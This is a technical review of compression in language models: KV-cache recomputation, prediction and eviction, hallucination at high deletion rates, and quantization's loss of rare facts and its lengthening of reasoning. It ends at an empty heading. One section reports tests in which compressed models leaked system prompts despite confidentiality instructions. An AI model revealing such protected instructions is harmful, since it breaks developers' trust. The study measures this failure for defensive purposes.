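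Xu's results cover only the output head, in texts of up to 128 tokens. The effect of a small direction in an earlier layer passes through many more calculations, and LASER shows that removing such directions sometimes helps.

### What the small directions do

According to Xu's summary of Cancedda's 2024 work, some of the output head's weak directions mainly support attention sinks inside the network, which is why removing them in the middle layers raises the loss.

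Directions that barely affect the logits directly also help to control the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found in 2024 that entropy neurons, a type of unit in the feed-forward blocks, write to these directions. This makes the final vector longer, so the last normalization scales it down more and shrinks every logit. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, doubling the vector's length would reduce the logits to 1 and 0 and the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. Xu reports that about 80% of these neurons' effect passed through the normalization in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and about 40% in Pythia.

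Xu held the normalization fixed in the main experiments, so those results show a separate, more direct role for the weakest band. Xu tested this role by pairing each text with a second text whose most probable token was the first text's runner-up. Copying the weakest band's component from the second text into the first moved the first text's prediction towards the runner-up. In nine of the ten models, the typical copy closed 15% to 54% more of the gap between the two predictions than a random replacement of the same length. When Xu chose the second texts at random, copying had no such effect on the first text's top two tokens, probably because the second texts gave both tokens almost no probability.

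## Fifth explanation: the cache holds the context many times over

Low-rank truncation shortens every token's keys and values, while eviction deletes the keys and values of some tokens. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) notes that developers of recent methods report deleting 80% to 90% of the cache with little loss on standard long-text tests. A natural explanation is that the cache stores the same information several times.

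The cache is redundant in several ways. A program can recompute all of it from the text, so it adds no information beyond the text. A copy of the model that needs less compute can predict most of it. Many heads and layers also store their own keys and values for the same token, so deleting one pair leaves others. Only this duplication across heads and layers helps explain why a model still works after losing part of its cache. Even then, much of what looks redundant is redundant only for the question used in the test.

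### Recomputing the cache

A layer's keys and values depend only on the residual stream that enters it and on the tokens' positions, so repeating the calculation gives the same numbers. Qasim and colleagues found that recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit in five small models with ordinary attention. They also ran six models without a cache, reprocessing the whole text for every new token. All six produced the same 30 tokens as they did with the cache but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

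The sixth model, Gemma 3-4B, limits most of its layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. Layer-by-layer recomputation did not reproduce those layers' positions and limits, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. The drop comes from a fault in the procedure rather than from anything extra in the cache, since Gemma's output was also identical when it processed the text from the start.

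The residual stream in turn depends only on the text and the weights. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.9 on web text in tests by Nedelkoski and colleagues, so specifying a token takes log₂ 10.9, or 3.4 bits, on average. The cache uses 1,048,576 bits per token.

We can't infer from that ratio how much of the cache a model can lose, because attention reads the cached numbers and cannot work out missing ones. Similarly, a person who can only look up answers in a multiplication table needs every entry, even though the rules of arithmetic determine them all.

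Qasim and colleagues built KV-Direct, a method that deletes the keys and values of old tokens, keeps their residual vectors, and recomputes the keys and values when needed. They compared it with five eviction methods on two Qwen2.5 models, with room in the cache for 32 to 384 tokens of a 512-token context. KV-Direct matched every token of the original output, while the eviction methods matched 5% to 28%. The algebra guarantees a perfect match for KV-Direct, so the test mainly shows how much eviction changes a small model's exact wording.

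KV-Direct's memory savings are doubtful. For Gemma 3-4B, Qasim and colleagues count 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB, because they assume one residual vector can serve all 34 layers. But each layer's keys and values come from the residual stream at that layer. Saving a vector for every layer would take 170 KB, more than the cache it replaces. If only one were saved, the model would have to rerun the later layers over all the old tokens, which is the work the cache exists to avoid.

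The published algorithm saves a vector at every layer, but the memory formula counts only one, so the reported drop in peak memory over a 20-turn conversation, from 103 MB to 42 MB, is hard to interpret. In a timing test, recomputing the keys and values of 500 tokens took 20 to 30% as long as reading them from memory, but that time includes only the multiplication by the key and value matrices, not any rerun of the layers.

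*XQuant* (2025) describes a scheme that saves a rounded copy of each layer's input. If each head has its own keys and values, a layer's input is half the size of its keys and values together, so the scheme halves the memory even before rounding. It would not do so in Llama-3.1-8B, whose query heads share keys and values, because a layer's input there has 4,096 numbers and the key and value vectors have only 2,048 in total.

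A variant of XQuant stores the differences between the inputs to successive layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so these inputs are much alike, and their differences cover a smaller range than the inputs themselves. Rounding the differences to a given number of bits therefore causes less error.

### Predicting the cache

Recomputing the cache exactly requires the full model. *Speculative KV coding* (Finn, 2026) predicts the cache with a model that takes less compute to run, then stores only enough bits to correct the prediction.

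The method uses arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to more likely values. If a program assigns probability p to the correct value, that value's code takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A value with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/256 takes 8.

The sender runs both the full model and the predictor on the text. It uses the predictor's cache to estimate each number in the full model's cache. Measurements on sample text show how far off these estimates usually are. From the estimates and their usual errors, the coder assigns a probability to every possible value and uses these probabilities to compress the true values. The receiver runs the same predictor on the same text, gets the same probabilities and recovers the full model's cache exactly.

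Finn's predictor is a copy of the full model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Finn tested it on Qwen3 models of six sizes, using web text that was not used to measure the misses.

| Model | 16-bit cache, bits per number | Compression | 8-bit cache, bits per number | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.74 | 2.4 times | 2.59 | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.18 | 2.6 times | 2.22 | 3.6 times |
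| Qwen3-32B | 5.92 | 2.7 times | 2.05 | 3.9 times |

Some of the saving on 16-bit caches does not come from prediction, because the numbers are unevenly distributed and ordinary lossless compression already reduces them to about 11 bits each. On the 8-bit caches, 2.05 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 0.24 for the correct value, compared with 1/256 if all values were equally likely. Rounding the cache to 8 bits loses information, so the full reduction of nearly 8 times from 16 bits is not lossless.

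The remaining 2 bits measure the difference between the predictor and the full model, not how much information about the text the cache holds. If the predictor were the full model, no bits would remain, but the receiver would have recomputed the cache and gained nothing. Finn calls the work an early research note and has not yet shown that the memory saved justifies the computation needed to run the predictor.

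Like KV-Direct, this method works only for a program that has the text and can repeat most of the model's calculation, so it does not explain why a model tolerates permanently losing cache entries. But it supports the second explanation, that small changes to the weights do little harm, because rounding every weight to 8 bits left the cache close to the original after dozens of layers. The match was better in larger models.

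### How eviction methods choose tokens

An eviction method has to choose which tokens to keep before the model has generated the text that may depend on them. StreamingLLM (2023) chooses by position, keeping the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and a window of the most recent ones, and deleting everything in between.

H2O, from the same year, gives each token j a score equal to the attention it has received from later tokens:

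s_j = Σ α_ij, summed over all later tokens i

Here α_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. H2O keeps the tokens with the highest scores, along with the most recent ones, because few later tokens have attended to those yet. A token that received a weight of 0.001 from each of 1,000 later tokens scores 1, while a newer token that received 0.05 from each of 10 scores 0.5.

SnapKV (2024) counts only the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. If the prompt ends with a question, those tokens tend to attend to the passages that answer it, and SnapKV keeps those passages.

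Recent methods refine both the scores and the division of cache space. Expected Attention (2025) estimates how much attention future queries will give to each token. AdaKV ranks the entries of different heads together, so some heads keep more tokens than others. *DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) divides the space unevenly between layers. It also tests a score that multiplies a token's attention by the length of its value vector, since attention to a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the output.

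Most of these methods score each token once and permanently delete those with low scores. Others, such as Quest and Loki, keep the whole cache and select the relevant parts for each new query. *SpeCache* keeps the complete cache in the computer's main memory, which is larger and easier to expand than the graphics processor's memory.

### Many routes to the same token

Llama-3.1-8B stores 256 key-value pairs for every token, one for each of 8 heads in each of 32 layers. Staniszewski and Łańcucki found that different heads usually produce dissimilar keys for the same token, so these pairs are not literal copies. But the model may be able to retrieve the same fact from several of them, and an eviction method that chooses separately in each head may delete a token's pair in one head and keep its pair in another.

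Ananthanarayanan and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Suppose k heads can each reach a piece of evidence, and each head keeps the token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one head keeps it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With eight such heads, the chance of losing the token everywhere is as follows.

| Share of cache deleted | Chance that all eight heads lose the token |
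|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Deleting half the cache is almost harmless in this example, but raising the deleted share from 70% to 90% multiplies the risk by seven. Real heads are unlikely to be independent. If the same tokens tend to score highly in different heads, a token deleted from one head is more likely to be missing from the others.

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tested duplication across layers more directly. They deleted low-scoring tokens from one layer's cache at a time, left the other layers' caches complete, and measured output quality. In some layers the deletion had almost no effect or even helped slightly, which suggests that the model could get the information it needed elsewhere. In a few layers it sharply reduced quality and tended to shorten the model's summaries. These sensitive layers differed between models and between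 collections of documents.

Attention also copies information from token to token. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She studied in Paris", the residual stream at "She" may contain the fact that the word refers to Curie. The keys and values for "She" can carry that fact even after the program deletes the entries for the name. A long text may also mention the same person ten times. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues found that answers naming people and places stayed fairly accurate as they deleted more of the cache, and they suggest that the surviving mentions were often enough.

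Developers remove some of this duplication when they design a model, for example by letting query heads share keys and values. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* lists KV sharing among the new design choices in Gemma 4. Models built this way should have less duplication left for eviction to remove.

### The rise in hallucination near 90%

To find out when no routes remain, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote seven sets of passages and questions about invented people, places and things, so that a model has to answer from the text.

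| Task | Length of passage | What the questions require |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | About 175 words | Facts about one subject |
| Knowledge manipulation | 32 words | Details from a short biography, such as a last name |
| Multi presence | About 500 words | Facts about something mentioned repeatedly |
| Multi entity | About 500 words | Telling several related subjects apart |
| Long context | About 1,100 words | Facts spread over a longer text |
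| Coreference | 44 words | Noticing a swapped pronoun and answering "I don't know" |
| Hops | About 1,100 words | Following a chain of linked subjects |

They tested two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the tokens with Expected Attention, then deleted up to 90% of the cache using either AdaKV or a method that prunes each stretch of text separately. In one condition, the models received the questions only after the deletion. In the other, a list of possible questions came before the passage and could influence which tokens were kept.

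Moderate deletion lowered scores on simple questions only slightly. On the short biographies, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 91 to 92 out of 100 with the full cache and stayed above 90 until the program had deleted about 40% of it. On chains of linked subjects, they scored only 32 and 27 with the full cache, and these scores fell faster. Scores also fell early on questions that required the model to combine phrases from different parts of a passage.

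Near 90% compression, hallucinations (answers that the passage did not support) rose steeply in all the models. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues explain this with the Global Eviction Ratio, the share of answer-relevant tokens that no head retains. The ratio also rose steeply near 90% and correlated strongly with hallucination.

The explanation is plausible, because a model cannot read an answer from tokens that no head still stores unless later tokens carry a copy of it. But the correlation is weak support, because deleting more of the cache raises the ratio and also does other damage, so the ratio and the damage would rise together even if the ratio had no effect of its own. A better test would hold the amount of deletion fixed and compare questions whose answer tokens survived in at least one head with those whose answer tokens survived in none.

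The results of Ananthanarayanan and colleagues do not establish their claim that the rise in hallucination is a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing. They tested deletion only up to 90%, so they could not see whether hallucination levels off beyond that point or keeps rising faster. Their formula for surviving routes gives a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, with no special point at 90%. On the passages with several subjects, the scores of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B fell roughly in a straight line.

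The 90% figure may also hold only for short passages. Deleting 90% of a 32-word biography leaves each head with a few tokens on average, while the same deletion in a 100,000-token document leaves 10,000. That may be more than enough to answer one question but far too few to write a summary.

### Failures when the tokens survive

Some answers went wrong even though the relevant tokens were still in the cache. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute these failures to rigidity, meaning that too many heads depend on the same token. Suppose eight of a layer's ten heads attend mainly to one word. If the program deletes that word, all eight must shift at once to other tokens, which may not lead to the answer.

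To measure how much the heads agree, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues counted the different tokens that were the top choice of at least one head and divided by the number of heads. In the Llama models, heads agreed most in the early layers and less in later ones. In the Qwen models, heads agreed less in the early layers and converged in the last ones. This difference might make the two families fragile at different depths, but rigidity is still only a possible explanation because the study did not change the heads' agreement to see whether the failures changed with it.

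They also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the type of answer, such as a person or a place, from the residual stream. Probe scores sometimes fell early while the model kept answering correctly, and sometimes stayed high while the model hallucinated. The residual stream can evidently contain the right type of answer even when the model answers wrongly. The probes did not test whether it also contained the answer itself, and it may well still indicate that the answer is a city after the information about which city is lost.

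### Losing one instruction and keeping another

Real prompts often contain several instructions that all apply at once, whereas questions about a passage of facts usually come one at a time. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested compression on such prompts with a version of IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as a requirement to answer in a particular language. They compressed the cache of the prompt in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B using StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm. TOVA drops the tokens with the lowest attention, and K-Norm keeps keys with a small length, which tend to receive more attention.

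Some instructions failed at much lower compression than others. With StreamingLLM, Llama followed the language instruction almost every time at low compression, but in prompts with several instructions its compliance soon fell sharply as compression increased. An average score would hide this difference, because a model that ignores one instruction in ten can still score well.

Chen and colleagues then examined system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Each prompt contained an instruction to keep the prompt confidential and instructions on how to answer. When the confidentiality instruction came first, the models still answered as required even at high compression, but they increasingly revealed the confidential text when asked. At the highest compression they revealed less, because too little of the text remained for them to repeat. When the instructions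 on how to answer came first, the models' compliance with them dropped quickly instead.

Part of the cause is that some methods delete far more of one instruction than of the other. For example, a prompt might contain a confidentiality instruction of 80 tokens, followed by 120 tokens about how to answer. If the cache has room for 100 tokens, StreamingLLM might keep the first 4 and the last 96, which leaves 5% of the first instruction and 80% of the second.

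Chen and colleagues gave each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length, in this example 40 tokens for the first and 60 for the second. They scored the change by averaging the gain in following instructions and the reduction in leaked text, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For compression between 40% and 70%, StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. The total number of stored tokens stayed the same, so the earlier failures cannot have been due only to a lack of space.

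Equal shares are not enough, however, since they raised H2O's score by only 0.02 on Qwen and 0.01 on Llama, and the Llama gain is within the spread of the results. K-Norm already deleted tokens from the two instructions at similar rates, yet the models still followed them poorly, apparently because it kept the wrong tokens within each one. Protecting the key sentence of the confidentiality instruction helped Qwen more, raising H2O's score by 0.11 and K-Norm's by 0.08. Some words can be deleted from an instruction with little effect, but deleting a word such as "not" changes its meaning completely.

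### Redundant for one question but not for the next

Tests that ask for a single fact reveal little of this damage. They usually hide one sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask about it at the end. The model needs only a few tokens to answer, and the sentence stands out from its surroundings. If the eviction method runs after the model has read the question, as SnapKV normally does, it can use the question to choose which tokens to keep. The model can then get a perfect score even if much of the other text has been lost.

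Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens contains 100 facts of 20 tokens each, and a program deletes 90% of the cache. If the program has the question before it deletes anything, it can keep the 20 tokens that matter, and the model can answer every time. Without the question, it can keep at most 50 of the facts in the remaining 1,000 tokens. The model will then fail on at least half of the possible questions, assuming that every head keeps the same tokens and that later tokens hold no copies of the deleted facts. If heads keep different tokens, more facts survive, but fewer heads hold each one.

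So the unused 90% is redundant only once we know the question, whereas duplication across heads protects the model whatever the question is. A test that reveals the question before deletion cannot distinguish these two kinds of redundancy, because the model can answer correctly with either. Deleting first and then asking many questions about all parts of the text would come closer to measuring duplication. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this in one of their two conditions, though with fairly short passages.

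Even crude deletion from the cache may not lower scores on tests with very short inputs. When Qasim and colleagues kept only the latest 64 tokens in SmolLM2-135M's cache, the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 26.5 to 65.3, but its HellaSwag score stayed at 39.4%, probably because most HellaSwag questions are short enough to lose little or nothing.

Giving the eviction method the question in advance does not always help either. Suppose someone asks who led the archaeological project at a certain city. The text may name the project in one place and its leader in another, without mentioning the city again. The sentence about the leader then has little in common with the question, so its importance becomes clear only after the model has found the project. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that this is why answers to multi-step questions can remain fragile even when the method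 is given the question first.

Showing the model the questions early can also lower its score. On the passages with swapped pronouns, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.9 without the list of questions and 52.0 with it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute the drop to the questions' effect on pruning, but their table lists both scores under the full, unpruned cache, so the list itself must have caused the drop.

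Rounding depends much less than eviction on guessing which tokens the model will need, because a 4-bit cache keeps an approximate version of every token. If a model does well with a rounded cache, it can work with imprecise keys and values, whereas good results after eviction may only mean that the test questions were about the tokens that were kept.

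## What is lost first: rare facts and long reasoning

Like eviction, rounding may remove information that a test hardly measures, but the information at risk is what the model learned in training, not the text it has just read. A 4-bit model that scores as well as the original may therefore have kept everything or lost some of it. Rounding could leave all the stored information intact if models tolerate it because most of each weight's bits are unused. But if they tolerate it only because the loss is flat on average, a model could lose information that matters in one sentence out of a thousand, and its average loss would barely change.

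Tests of small models support the second possibility. Rounding most harms their recall of rare words and of facts that few other models can reproduce. Models that write out long reasoning also tend to lose more accuracy on hard problems than on easy ones, and with 3-bit weights they often write more and answer less accurately.

### Facts that few other models know

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. They rotated the input to every matrix and rounded it to 4 bits. They also clipped the largest values to a limit, which makes the rounding step smaller for the rest, and chose the limit that gave the lowest perplexity. The table gives perplexity and the share of correct answers, before and after, on a thousand questions from each of two general-knowledge sets.

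| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 56.2% → 50.3% | 21.5% → 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 53.4% → 45.9% | 18.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 | 47.3% → 41.1% | 22.4% → 17.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 35.5% → 29.6% | 14.4% → 11.3% |

Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while the number of correct answers fell by 10–23%. The Qwen3-4B figures are for the full-width rotation, which does less harm than the block-wise rotation.

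These percentages measure different things, so comparing them shows little on its own. A 10% rise in perplexity means the probability of the correct token falls by about 9% on average. If every token suffered equally, a three-token answer would become 25% less probable. So accuracy could fall by a larger percentage than perplexity rises, even if rounding did no special harm to facts.

Other tests make it more likely that closed-book recall is especially harmed. When the answer was in a short passage the model had just read, scores fell by at most 6%, even with the block rotation. On questions about long documents, they fell by 8% to 15%. Perplexity was still a good guide to which setting was worse. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the one with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book answers.

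The best evidence is which questions the models stopped answering correctly. Across both sets, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 44 to 58 right that it had previously got wrong. Sathyanarayanan and Xu argue that noise alone would have made these two numbers closer, but their argument is weak for open-ended questions, where a random change rarely turns a wrong answer into the right one.

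They then counted how many of the other three unrounded models could answer each question. When rounded, three of the models lost 43% to 51% of the facts that no other model knew, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others knew. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 43% and 19% respectively, though it had only 18 facts that no other model knew. Different ways of rounding the same model also tended to remove the same facts. The overlap was 1.1 to 2.6 times what chance would produce.

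Rounding removes more of the facts that no other model knows than of those that all of them know, even when the model was similarly confident in both, so uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the probability that each unrounded model gave to the correct answer and divided the questions into four groups by this probability. Within each group, pooled over the four models, rounding removed 38% to 56% of the facts that no other model knew and 9% to 12% of those that all of them knew.

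A regression that included both factors gave the same result. Each additional model that knew a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46, and the model's own confidence then added almost nothing to the prediction. If a fact has a 50% chance of being lost when no other model knows it, that chance falls to about 9% when three other models know it (odds of 0.46³, or about 0.1).

This control is good but incomplete, because the confidence measure is imprecise. If we pick one question a model answered correctly and one it got wrong, its confidence is higher on the first only 70% to 75% of the time, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses that the measure failed to identify. The number of other models that get a fact right is also only a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in training, which nobody counted. The capacity tests with invented biographies cannot show whether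 rare facts are lost first, because they usually presented every fact equally often.

### Whether the lost facts are gone

In these runs, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded only the activations, so every weight kept its original value. The facts were still stored in the network, but the calculation that retrieves them failed. Sathyanarayanan and Xu instead describe the lost answers as knowledge that rounding removes. When they also rounded the weights to 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost 13.3 points on TriviaQA instead of 5.9.

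So a model may still store a fact that it gets wrong, and one right answer does not prove that it has kept the rest. Researchers have found that rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that developers had trained it to forget, which suggests that such training moves many of the weights by less than a rounding step.

The lost-facts analysis is therefore evidence about how easily a model can retrieve what it stores. Common facts may have a wider margin for error, perhaps because training reinforced them more often. If so, a quantized model can keep most of its score by recalling the facts with wide margins, even if it loses nearly half of those with narrow margins.

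### Words that a model can write but not define

*Saying, Not Knowing* tests a similar idea by rounding the weights of 27 models with between 0.35 and 14 billion parameters. The models are in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. At the lowest precision, Q2_K, the files average about 2.6 bits per weight.

For each of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", each model had to write three sentences that included the word and, as a separate task, define it in one sentence. A program compared the definitions with lists of synonyms. As a check, two other language models graded all roughly 98,000 definitions, and the losses they measured differed from the program's by less than 3 percentage points on average.

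In every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, quantization degraded definitions of words more than sentences using them. Before quantization, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At Q2_K, it answered that the word was not recognized English, yet it still wrote a sentence about deciding to "take a dirge through Europe".

The first task is easier than the second because the prompt contains the word, so the model only has to copy it, and the scoring does not check whether the sentence makes sense. This alone may explain why copying survives. For a fairer comparison, the study also asked some of the models to define 100 common words, so that both kinds of word were tested on the same task. The last two columns of the table give the change in the number of correct definitions at Q2_K.

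| Model | Sentences with the rare word | Correct definitions of rare words | Change, rare words | Change, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 93% → 85% | 69% → 40% | −42% | +4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% | −44% | −12% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% | −49% | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% | −61% | −30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% | −67% | −37% |
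| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% | −14% | +4% |

Rare words lost more than common ones in all eight of the smallest models, and the difference was statistically significant in six. One of the eight had no Q2_K file, so its result is from 3-bit quantization.

Even among the rare words, most of the small models lost the rarest ones more often. Of the words that LFM2-1.2B had defined correctly, it lost 51% of the rarest third and 21% of the most frequent third. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the figures were 80% and 53%. Of the seven small models with a Q2_K file, all but Qwen2.5-0.5B showed this pattern. The pattern is weaker, and significant in only two models, when the analysis includes words that a model never knew and so could not lose.

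The correlation between vocabulary size and damage was close to zero, which is evidence against tokenization as an explanation. Tokenizers split rare words into more pieces, and a larger vocabulary splits fewer of them, so models with large vocabularies should have lost less if tokenization were the cause. The number of parameters was a strong predictor. Fifteen of the 19 models with more than 2.5 billion parameters lost at most 14% of their definitions, Phi-4-mini lost 43%, and the other three stopped working almost completely.

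The standard 4-bit files did not measurably worsen definitions in any model with at least a billion parameters. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found clear losses of facts at 4 bits in models of this size, but they rounded activations, which are harder to round than weights. The tests also differ, and a rare word probably appears in training data more often than an obscure fact.

Perplexity again rose when the models were damaged, but the size of the rise did not reliably show how much a model had lost. At Q2_K, perplexity rose by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, yet the first model lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%. Over nine sets of files, the ones with the largest rise in perplexity did tend to lose the most definitions, so perplexity can still rank settings fairly well.

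Rare knowledge may not always be lost first. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in eleven ways, and the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. This does not directly conflict with the other study, because Wu and colleagues measured popularity by visits to encyclopedia pages and used larger models, which barely lost any rare words in that study. Still, almost all the evidence that rare knowledge is lost first comes from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for larger ones.

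### Answers that change while the average does not

*Saying, Not Knowing* summarizes a study in which Hua and colleagues (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Most switches were on questions where the original model had been least certain.

Larger models change fewer of their answers when quantized, but Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B still changed 3% to 8% of its answers at 4 bits.

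When two answers are almost equally probable, a switch between them may mean almost no change in what the model knows. Counting these switches can therefore overstate the information lost, although average accuracy understates the change from rounding. The closed-book results are more informative than either measure, because losses there greatly outnumbered gains and followed a pattern that confidence did not explain.

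Automatic scoring can also miss damage simply because it checks only part of the output. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which quantization lowered scores in Japanese by 1.7% on automatic tests and by 16% when people judged answers to realistic prompts. Similarly, a model with a compressed cache followed one instruction but lost another.

### Long chains of reasoning

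Most of the tests so far require short answers. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, so errors have many more chances to affect the result. Suppose a model never corrects its mistakes, and rounding raises the share of steps with a mistake from 1% to 1.2%. The chance of finishing a 10-step problem without a mistake falls only from 90% to 89%, but for a 100-step problem it falls from 37% to 30%. Real models can correct mistakes, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect.

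*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. Most were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model, R1. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, for the Qwen models with the best rounding method in each setting.

| What is rounded | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
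|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache at 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights at 4 bits | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Cache at 4 bits | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weights at 3 bits | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Weights, activations and cache at 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

Liu and colleagues count a loss of up to one point as lossless and conclude that both W8A8 and W4A16 can meet this standard. W8A8 meets it in every model, but the 1.5B and 14B models lose more than one point with 4-bit weights, so "nearly lossless" would be more accurate. Choosing the best method in each setting also favours lucky results, as the gains at 8 bits suggest.

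Accuracy fell more on harder problems. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 14B model fell from 55.8% to 47.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, but only from 93.9% to 93.4% on the school problems in GSM8K. The 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME and nothing on GSM8K. Its AIME loss is only five of the 120 problems, so it could be chance. These results also don't show that longer reasoning caused the larger drop, because AIME problems need longer reasoning but are harder in other ways too.

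How a model learned to reason may also affect how well it tolerates quantization. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while the 32B model that learned from R1's reasoning lost 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces more specialized and fragile behaviour, but this is speculation because the comparison involves only two models.

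### Do rounded models reason for longer?

Liu and colleagues state in their summary that quantized models do not write longer outputs, but two other studies report that they do. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested most of the same models, and *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Qwen3 models with rounded weights.

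The Qwen3 results in the next table are from Lian and colleagues, and the results for the R1-trained models are from Lotfi and colleagues. The two groups used different sets of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a model.

| Precision | Model | Method | Average score | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 72.5 → 73.2 | +8% |
| 4-bit weights | Qwen3-30B | GPTQ | 74.8 → 74.6 | +4% |
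| 4-bit weights | Qwen3-30B | Nearest rounding | 74.8 → 75.6 | +43% |
| 3-bit weights | Qwen3-30B | GPTQ | 74.8 → 74.7 | +19% |
| 3-bit weights | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 72.5 → 45.7 | +276% |
| 3-bit weights | R1-trained Qwen, 1.5B | GPTQ | 48.5 → 37.8 | +34% |
| 3-bit weights | R1-trained Qwen, 1.5B | AWQ | 48.5 → 29.0 | +150% |
| 3-bit weights | R1-trained Qwen, 14B | GPTQ | 70.7 → 65.5 | −2% |
| 3-bit weights | R1-trained Llama, 8B | AWQ | 61.3 → 46.8 | +5% |
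| W4A4KV4 | R1-trained Qwen, 14B | FlatQuant | 70.7 → 70.7 | −1% |

The studies conflict much less when we compare results at the same precision. In their detailed results, Liu and colleagues found that output lengths stayed close to the original with 8-bit rounding, 4-bit weights or a 4-bit cache. Outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights, and also when weights, activations and cache were all 4-bit (W4A4KV4), especially in the 1.5B model. Lotfi and colleagues also found little change under mild quantization. All three studies show that heavy rounding can make small models write more.

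The results still differ somewhat at 4-bit weights. Lian and colleagues found 4% to 14% more tokens with methods that choose the rounded weights carefully, and about 43% more with nearest rounding, which the other two groups did not use. An increase of a few percent could easily count as "close" in Liu's results.

Differences in how the studies selected each token may also contribute. Lian and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can make a model repeat itself, whereas the others sampled from the model's probabilities. Lian's averages also come from only 100 questions per test, or 30 for AIME, and a single test can dominate them. Qwen3-4B's average increase of 276% includes 957% on a programming test and only 45% on AIME.

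The results also vary a lot at the same precision. At 3 bits, several methods lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning, from 25% with ParoQuant, which rotates pairs of channels before rounding, to 292% with HQQ, which uses no sample text. With GPTQ, the 14B model's reasoning hardly changed in length, even though its score fell five points. Lotfi reports no loss for this model at W4A4KV4, while Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 4.5 points with the same method, so small differences in these scores are unreliable.

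Quantization can lengthen a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. With nearest rounding to 4 bits, Qwen3-30B wrote 43% more and scored slightly higher, so accuracy alone does not reveal the change in how the model reaches its answers. Lian and colleagues split the reasoning into steps, compared the steps with a model that measures similarity of meaning, and found more near-repetitions after 3-bit rounding.

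The extra tokens can also cancel the time that rounding saves. Rounding to 4 bits let Qwen3-4B produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet a varied set of reasoning problems took 292 seconds instead of 285. In a test of software tool use over several turns, 4-bit weights made Qwen3-4B write 13% more reasoning, though it called the tools about as often as before.

### Whether the extra length causes errors

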